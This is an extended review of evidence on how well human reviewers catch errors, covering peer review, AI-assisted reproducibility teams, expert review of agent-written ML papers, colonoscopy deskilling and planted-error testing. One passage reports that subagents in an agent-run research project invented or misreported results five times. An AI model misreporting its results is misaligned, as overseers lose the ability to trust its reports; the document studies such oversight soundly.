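In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent 262 reviewers for the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious report of a drug trial, with ten major and 13 minor errors planted in it. The reviewers who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight errors of method, analysis or interpretation to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet published. Reviewers found two of them on average.

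*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a later, larger trial by the *BMJ*, which also tested whether training helps. The team randomised 607 of the journal's reviewers, some of whom received training face to face or from a self-study package. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, or 29% to 33%, depending on the paper. Individual reviewers differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the paper with the lowest average.

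Both trained groups found more major errors than the control group soon after training, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in scientific publishing. Trained reviewers spent no longer on their reviews and were more likely to recommend rejection. The fading benefit fits Bainbridge's view that people retain little of what they are taught unless they practise it regularly, although the trial did not test that explanation.

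Other trials also suggest that training helps little. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, examined ten studies covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of reviewers' reports, though results varied widely between trials.

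Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, since someone who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. Reviewers also had limited time, spending an average of just under two hours on each paper in the *BMJ* trial. In either case, an unreported error can still do harm if an editor publishes the paper.

Journals usually ask several people to review a paper, but this helps less than one might expect because some errors are harder to find than others. If each of three independent reviewers had a one-in-three chance of finding any given error, at least one would find it 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each error in the easier half and a 7% chance in the harder half, which is still about a third overall. Three reviewers would then find 94% of the easier errors, but only 20% of the harder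 ones and 57% of the total. Extra reviewers with similar knowledge would mostly report the same errors again.

### Teams with the data, the code and ChatGPT

A reviewer of an agent-run experiment can read the code and run it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with published social science, and whether AI helps, in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (*PNAS*). The 288 participants, who ranged from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams of about three at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team received a paper from economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code.

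The organisers had chosen 12 papers with coding errors that they knew about but had not yet made public. These errors were natural, unlike the ones planted in the medical manuscripts. They included badly merged datasets, wrongly defined variables and analyses that differed from the paper's description, all of which can also occur in machine-learning experiments.

The organisers randomly assigned the teams to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves, though the organisers relied on the teams' honesty to enforce this.

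Each team had seven hours to reproduce the published numbers by rerunning the original code, look for errors, and propose and carry out two robustness checks. Robustness checks are extra analyses that test whether a result depends on the original authors' choices. The organisers counted a check as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the paper's method. They also counted as good any rerun in which a team tried to correct a major error, meaning one that could in theory affect the claims the team was testing.

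| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the published numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
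| Carried out at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% |
| Carried out two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

AI-led teams did worst on every measure. AI-assisted teams did about as well as human-only teams, except that they found fewer than half as many major errors. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the gap at 1.0 major error per team, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. The three groups reported similar numbers of false alarms.

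The study's working paper from January 2025, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reported that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors than AI-led teams. In the published version, the adjusted difference is about 0.3 and is not statistically significant.

On average, the 103 teams missed 85% of the known errors. The adjusted estimates imply detection rates of about 22% for human-only teams, 18% for AI-assisted teams and 7% for AI-led teams. Yet nearly all the human-only and AI-assisted teams had reproduced the published numbers. Since every paper contained known errors, the teams were mostly reproducing results from faulty code, as one would expect when code is rerun unchanged.

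The gap between 22% and 18% is small and could be due to chance, even though human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors. The gap may be small because these percentages include minor errors, which AI-assisted teams found slightly more often. The number of major errors found also varied widely between teams. Human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more than all the other groups, so much of the advantage may have come from them. There is therefore some evidence that ChatGPT made people miss major errors, but it is not very strong.

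### Was it complacency?

Because the organisers assigned the teams at random, access to ChatGPT probably caused at least part of the gap in major errors. But the experiment did not measure how carefully anyone checked, so it can't show that automation complacency was the cause.

Participants had not come to trust ChatGPT in the way that usually leads to complacency. In focus groups with 25 participants after the events, people said their early optimism gave way to frustration, especially in the AI-led teams, as the model gave them false leads and lost track of long files. AI-assisted participants said they delegated small tasks, such as writing routine code and finding files, and kept control of the ideas. The focus-group participants already knew the study's main results, so their accounts may partly be explanations after the fact.

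AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found fewer errors of both kinds, though these differences were not statistically significant. This is the opposite of what one might expect if relying on ChatGPT had caused teams to miss errors. But the comparison isn't a fair test, because the teams chose how much to use ChatGPT, and the more diligent ones may have used it more.

Some other explanations fit at least as well. Writing prompts and checking answers takes time away from the code. ChatGPT's suggestions may also have drawn attention to less serious problems, as GPT-4's reviews seem to have done in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers with strong coding skills may have tried harder in human-only teams, and that other teams may have shifted some responsibility to the AI, which comes close to complacency. Participants had little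 outside pressure to be thorough, since they would become co-authors however well they did and could leave early.

The gap does not measure deskilling. The participants had learned to analyse data before the event, most of them presumably without ChatGPT, and seven hours is too short a time to lose that ability.

The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old. Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led result as a lower bound, and near-maximum scores on CORE-Bench suggest that current agents reproduce published results far more reliably, so the 37% figure should not be used to judge them. A better model would find more errors for its users but also give them more reason to stop looking, so it is harder to say how it would change the gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams.

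### Experts who had already worked on the question

Unlike the medical reviewers and the social scientists, the reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had spent months on the question addressed by the paper they reviewed. Kirgis and colleagues took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

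One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. For the other, the agent had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data became less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. The original authors set the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

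They rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. Engineering was not the problem, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical fault themselves. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no evidence that an agent had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. Five times, a subagent (a helper working for the main agent) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. In the personality project, the agent refuted its own main claim by giving a rival method the same training budget, a fair baseline comparison that agents often omit.

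The papers failed because their evidence was weak and their conclusions went too far. In the detector paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, wrote that in his experience those signals don't work, but he called the conclusion "a huge leap".

Nguyen also knew the earlier methods well. The agent recommended a detector of its own, but the paper's main text and appendix gave different descriptions of it. Nguyen recognised one as an existing method and the other as part of another team's work. He also knew that the code for D3M, one of the baselines, was public, and asked why the agent had written its own approximation of it. A reviewer who didn't know the code was public might have accepted that the new detector had beaten D3M, when it might only have beaten a poor approximation.

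In the personality paper, the agent failed to make its models cheat on tasks or become broadly harmful after narrow training. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, knew that both behaviours are difficult to produce at all, and thought the agent's small, home-made training sets were largely responsible. A reviewer without that knowledge might have read the failure as a finding about the models. Africa also noticed a missing control. To show that a change in the weights reflected a particular trait, the agent should have compared it with the change caused by ordinary training on general instructions.

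Close reading was enough to reveal other faults. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, so the measure was partly circular. The detector was tested mainly on artificial changes to data, where it scored 0.76 (guessing scores 0.5), but it scored only 0.60 on real changes. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted listed many of the same faults as Africa and Nguyen, including the circular measure and the home-made copies of baselines. But they mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and one tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

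The experts largely added a sense of which faults were fatal, which methods already existed and which failures to expect. This resembles the knowledge that Bainbridge thought operators could gain only by running the process themselves. Africa and Nguyen had gained it by doing the research that the agents were now attempting. Such experience is hard to get in ordinary use, because people delegate an experiment to an agent to avoid doing it themselves. Reviewers may have relevant experience from earlier projects, but they will have less of it if they delegated those too.

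Two reviews can't show how reliably such experts detect flaws. Nobody planted errors in the papers, so the reviews don't provide a detection rate. Both papers were also plainly poor, so the reviews don't show whether the experts would have caught a hidden flaw in a convincing paper. Nguyen guessed that some of the paper's technical details came from the agent's code repository, which suggests that he had not examined the repository.

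The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". He and Nguyen co-authored the evaluation, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated the detector project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw mostly the same weaknesses, though newer models may do better. Unlike the first agent, this one used a real dataset with changing data.

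### Errors that passed review at AI conferences

Reviewers at AI conferences rarely have this much knowledge of a paper's exact question. Submissions have grown so fast that conferences struggle to match papers with suitable reviewers. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments without verifying every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The committees may have disagreed about a paper's importance as well as its correctness, so these figures don't measure how many errors either committee missed.

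The best count of errors that survive review comes from Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025). In *To Err Is Human*, they used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, the conference ICLR and the journal TMLR for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs and numbers that contradict each other. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. Most were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one that might change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. For example, one ICLR paper listed a public dataset as having 30 million pairs of phrases when it had about 0.3 million.

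Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own earlier papers, of which the AI reviewer found 60%. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper.

This estimate is rough because the hand-checked mistakes all came from papers where the AI reviewer had flagged something potentially serious, and the planted mistakes may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

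Flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and the count also rose within the first ten pages alone. Authors may have made more mistakes, or overloaded reviewers may have caught fewer. The published papers aren't enough to tell which, because they don't show the mistakes that authors corrected during review.

These counts also leave out many of the flaws that matter most in an agent-run experiment. GPT-5 read only the papers and had instructions not to comment on experimental design. It could catch a table that contradicted the text, but it didn't have the code or logs, where a reviewer would find an overlap between training and test data or the 19 other methods an agent had tried.

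## Does relying on automation make people worse at checking?

Automation could lower a reviewer's detection rate by making them complacent, weakening a skill they once had, or keeping them from ever learning it. These problems need different remedies, though people often call all of them deskilling. Complacency can appear as soon as someone starts working with a reliable tool, and it should disappear once they check carefully again. A skill takes longer to fade, and the reviewer needs practice to regain it. Someone who never learned to find flaws in experiments needs to be taught.

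Complacency and loss of skill can lower the detection rate by the same amount. Suppose a reviewer examines the parts of a project that contain 80% of its flaws and recognises 60% of the flaws there, finding 48% overall. They will find only 24% if complacency halves the first share or if a loss of skill halves the second. A test that could distinguish the two causes is to tell the reviewer that a project contains a flaw and give them plenty of time to find it. A complacent reviewer should then do much better than usual, while a reviewer who lacks the skill should improve less.

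### Complacency and accountability

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this subject in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A researcher who plans the next experiment while checking the last one is in this position.

Automation bias means following an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. For example, a reviewer might not check how the code splits the data because an AI reviewer raised no concern about it, or might accept an agent's claim that it tuned the baseline even though the trace log shows only one run. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency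 and automation bias overlap and that both depend on how people direct their attention.

Experts are prone to both automation complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by choosing experienced reviewers, adding a second reviewer or reminding people to be careful. Giving reviewers fewer competing tasks looks more promising.

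Another possible remedy is to hold people accountable for their checking. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* (1998) by having airline pilots fly simulated flights with imperfect automation. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The team found this link only in a later analysis, and it may exist because careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there, so a reviewer's memory of having checked something may be wrong too.

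Accountability did help students in a later experiment by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). The students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps the pilots already felt responsible, so being told they were accountable added little. It probably matters what reviewers have to answer for. A company that judges researchers by how many experiments they complete gives them little reason to look for flaws.

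### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that people get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Hospitals measure performance by the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Unlike the detection rate for planted bugs, this figure doesn't measure how many adenomas the doctor missed, so it can fall either because doctors overlook more of them or because fewer patients have any.

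Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

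Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the team estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Despite the study's title, loss of skill through lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who come to rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the doctors kept looking in this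 way when they worked without AI, the problem was closer to complacency than to loss of skill.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Patients examined without AI were slightly younger in the later period, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. Margaret Zhou of Stanford University, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), thought that differences between the patients probably still affected the adjusted result. She also noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

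The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the earlier 28.4%. In randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about eight points on average, so the rate with AI should have gone up in Poland if nothing else had changed. A change in the patients would lower the rate both with and without AI, but so would a general loss of attention, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

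The decline also varied widely between doctors. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the men's decline could be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest declines, which would happen if those initial rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may mainly have found fewer of the less dangerous growths.

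Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted the examinations that found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

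| Doctors | Measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later | When the later examinations took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | In the same months as those with AI |
| 6 experienced, Norway | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | After the AI was removed |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | After the AI was removed |

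The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but the team saw no significant lasting gain or loss in either group. The less experienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% was higher than their starting rate mainly because those with high rates did more of the final examinations. If each doctor had done the same share of examinations as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%.

These results don't rule out a moderate decline. Among the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI, relative to before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that corresponds to a final rate of about 23% to 31%. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this interval, but its confidence interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps it.

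Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ because doctors recover after they stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Temporary complacency would fit both results, but the Norwegian team did not test doctors without AI during the phase when they were using it, so nobody knows whether their unaided performance had declined. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

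A third study weakens this explanation. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced, and that it improved faster among the doctors who already found the most. However, ordinary learning over those years could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling and found only the Polish study.

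Colonoscopy also differs from agent-run research in how much the person still does. A doctor using AI operates the camera and looks at the whole bowel, while the software only points things out. The doctor is more like a reviewer who reads an experiment alongside an AI reviewer's comments than a researcher who no longer runs experiments. Even a firm finding that doctors keep their skills would not show that such a researcher would keep theirs.

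### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The clearest example of skill loss comes from a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, which Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes. The study followed a single group of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues also showed weaknesses in diagnosis after years of automated flying. Both groups had used automation for much longer than the three months in Poland or the seven hours in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, so skill decay in ML researchers might also take years to become visible.

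Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested whether people learn to debug code that AI helps them write. In their randomised trial, 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. According to Scientific American, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors.

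*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study with similar results in high-school mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those who practised with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it. They did not notice that they had learned less. A version that gave hints but not full answers prevented the loss. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of coding studies, in which generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

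Their own experiment tested whether people would learn more if they knew how much they were relying on AI. The 704 participants practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without help. Those with AI could ask it for guidance or the complete answer. Between exercises, some of them received feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and raised the odds of success on the test by about 50%, enough to raise a 60% chance of answering a question correctly to about 69%. Some participants earned more points for asking for less help, but the team found no evidence that this reward changed either outcome.

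Fractions are much simpler than machine-learning experiments, and everyone practised and took the test within one short study. But the result suggests that a company may not have to ban agents to protect learning. It could instead show junior researchers which parts of their projects they have never done themselves, such as choosing a baseline or finding out why a training run failed.

Learning with AI does not always leave people less skilled. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six Polish doctors did without AI after training. Three had learned with AI and three without it. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although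 inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors learned to look more carefully because of frequent alerts during training.

The comparison is retrospective, and with only three doctors in each group, one unusually good doctor could account for much of the difference. The proposed explanation still makes sense, because these trainees did the examination themselves and the software immediately showed them what they might have overlooked. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial could get working code without finding out which parts they did not understand.

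### Could reviewing all day make people better at it?

The strongest objection to Bainbridge's argument is that reviewing is itself practice. A researcher who used to run a few projects a year may now review dozens, and will see more faulty baselines and strange learning curves than someone running every experiment by hand could. Reviewing also requires different skills from writing code. Researchers might lose the ability to write a training script from memory and still get better at telling whether one is correct.

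Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) reply on theoretical grounds in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire an ability by trying, failing and revising. Nobody, they argue, learns to paint by examining finished paintings or to prove theorems by reading completed proofs. But their argument is about learning to produce work, and an art critic may judge paintings well without being able to paint. It therefore doesn't settle whether people can learn to review by reviewing.

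The colonoscopy studies suggest that doing a task many times isn't enough to make someone good at it. In all three phases of the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in a larger share of examinations than the experienced ones did. The less experienced doctors may have overestimated the size of polyps or had patients with more polyps, and they also took slightly longer. But Pedersen and colleagues cite two other studies in which trainees outperformed senior doctors. In one, the trainees' detection rate stopped changing after a training period of 300 examinations. Similarly, in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, years of experience did not predict who found the planted bugs.

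A likely reason is a lack of feedback on mistakes. A doctor who removes a growth learns from the laboratory whether it was an adenoma, but usually hears nothing about growths they overlooked. A reviewer who wrongly approves an experiment also hears nothing unless somebody later finds the flaw. Doing dozens of reviews a week may therefore make the reviewer faster and more confident but not more accurate. The AI-trained doctors in the study by Orzeszko and colleagues got feedback on what they had overlooked, which may be why they did well.

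The objection is therefore plausible for reviewers who regularly learn what they missed. It is weaker for someone who approves agents' work all day and rarely hears about it again. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and if that is right, more reviewing will not reduce it. Reviewers can learn from feedback only if they can understand why a flaw was a flaw. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study had gained much of that understanding by running similar experiments themselves.

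### A study of ML researchers

No study seems to have tracked how often ML researchers catch errors as they hand experiments over to agents. Evidence from doctors, pilots, accountants and students makes a decline plausible, but it can't show how large the decline would be or how soon it would come.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials in medicine, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it. A similar trial could randomly assign researchers either to delegate their experiments to agents or to run them by hand for six months, then swap the groups. Companies may refuse to withhold agents from staff for that long. They could instead ask one group to run a single project by hand each month, or introduce a new agent to different teams at different times.

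Every few months, the researchers would review projects containing known flaws, with the code and logs but without AI. The sets of projects would have to be equally difficult, and different people would have to review them in different orders. Otherwise, lower scores on a harder set could look like a loss of skill, just as a change in patients could have in Poland. The team would also have to count false alarms, because someone who reports every line as suspicious will find every flaw.

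To separate complacency from lost skill, the researchers would review some projects as part of their ordinary work and others after being told there was a flaw to find. Complacency would better explain a decline only in the ordinary reviews, whereas a decline in both would probably mean they had lost some skill. A final test, after a month without agents, would show how much of any decline was temporary.

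The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose that the average researcher finds 50% of the flaws, that individual researchers' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that each one reviews projects with ten flaws in total. The variance of a researcher's score is then

0.50 × 0.50 / 10 + 0.15² = 0.0475.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

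2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0475 / 0.10² ≈ 75 researchers.

A crossover design could use fewer participants because it compares people with themselves, but effects from one period could carry over into the next. New researchers would need a separate trial, because many of them have never run experiments without agents and so have no earlier skill to lose. That trial would have to compare them with other beginners who learn by running experiments themselves, and follow both groups until they were reviewing work on their own.

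## Can planted errors measure and sustain reviewers' detection?

Reviewers can learn from the flaws they miss only if someone knows which flaws were there. Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts, but only as one-off experiments. A research group could plant errors in its ordinary work all year and track its detection rate over time. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Planting errors might also help reviewers find natural ones, because people are bad at finding things they seldom see, and planting makes errors less rare.

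### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' normal work over nine months. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common in the set they were reading. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that airport screeners miss rare targets too, in *Prevalence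 effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence in visual search*, write that people may stop searching too soon or demand more evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many misses are only hasty responses, since people corrected them when they had the chance. But the effect has been more persistent in harder searches, such as those of X-ray images of luggage. Hasty key presses also matter little when a reviewer has to write up a judgement, though stopping too soon could still matter a great deal.

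Detection also depends on how often each kind of target appears. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An ML reviewer who is used to seeing reports that don't match the code, a common flaw in agents' work, could therefore still overlook a rarer flaw such as data leakage.

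As agents improve, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws, but the number they miss could still fall. At the rates in the 2005 experiment, people searching 1,000 displays would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. These searches take seconds, while a reviewer may reason about an experiment for hours, so the effect on reviewers could be much smaller or larger.

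### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports use a system called threat image projection, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes in *Aviation Security* (2016). Software adds a picture of a gun, an explosive or another threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to identify the threat and call for a search.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that airport screeners who spot a planted threat learn immediately that it was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Many countries require airports to use this system, mainly to train and monitor staff.

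Little public evidence shows whether projecting fake threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. GAO did not publish the detection scores because they were incomplete. Some airports' results were missing in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014 because of incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had not done a nationwide analysis of the results it did have. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95% for baggage screeners. Projecting threats evidently doesn't guarantee good detection, but we can't tell from such a figure how screeners would have done without it.

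The TSA also runs covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. In 2015, it concluded that earlier results from one of its two covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the reported pass rates were probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. An ML group would need to record the results of its planted-error tests automatically and have an outsider check them from the start.

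### Whether planted targets improve detection

The best evidence that planting helps comes from laboratory searches. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L. In the first experiment, 25 of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one version, they mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after they answered. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, even though they got no feedback on those.

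A later experiment measured the gain from planted displays in 32 students searching for two targets, T and O. The students found 68.0% of the rare targets without planted displays and 75.6% with them. Eye tracking showed that, with planted displays, they looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but did not examine more shapes before giving up.

The choice of planted errors matters. In a search task with two targets, when all the planted displays contained the same target, people got no better at finding the other. Similarly, a reviewer who keeps seeing planted duplicates may look harder for duplicates but get no better at noticing a weak baseline.

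Becker and colleagues concluded from their final experiment that the gain came from people expecting more targets, not from feedback alone. If so, the gain may last only while people keep encountering planted targets. The experiments tested attention over a single session, so they can't show whether planted errors preserve, over several years, a reviewer's ability to diagnose a flaw. Feedback may matter more for that ability.

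It is uncertain whether planted errors increase false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase, but their targets were distinct letters that people rarely reported by mistake. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did so, and they also increased false alarms.

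A second reviewer might be just as useful as planted errors. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that inserting test cases "does not improve sensitivity over double screening". Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading inconclusive and note that it can be very expensive. Double reading also doesn't show how many errors both readers missed, and estimating that number is the main reason to plant errors.

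### Estimating how many errors remain

Software engineers call this use of planted errors fault seeding. They add a known number of errors to a program, have reviewers search it, and assume they find natural errors at the same rate as planted ones. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging some and seeing what share of a later catch has tags.

Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a set of projects. Reviewers find 15 of them, along with 30 natural errors. The detection rate for planted errors is 15/20, or 75%, so

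Estimated natural errors = 30 / 0.75 = 40.

The reviewers have found 30 of these, so about 10 remain.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that both kinds are equally easy to find. If natural errors are half as easy, the detection rate for them is 37.5%:

Estimated natural errors = 30 / 0.375 = 80

In that case 50 remain, five times as many, although the reviewers reported exactly the same errors.

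Chance adds more uncertainty. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors (75%), their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Even if natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the total number of natural errors could be anywhere from about 34 to 56. False alarms inflate the estimate. If 6 of the 30 reported natural errors were not errors at all, the estimated total falls from 40 to 32.

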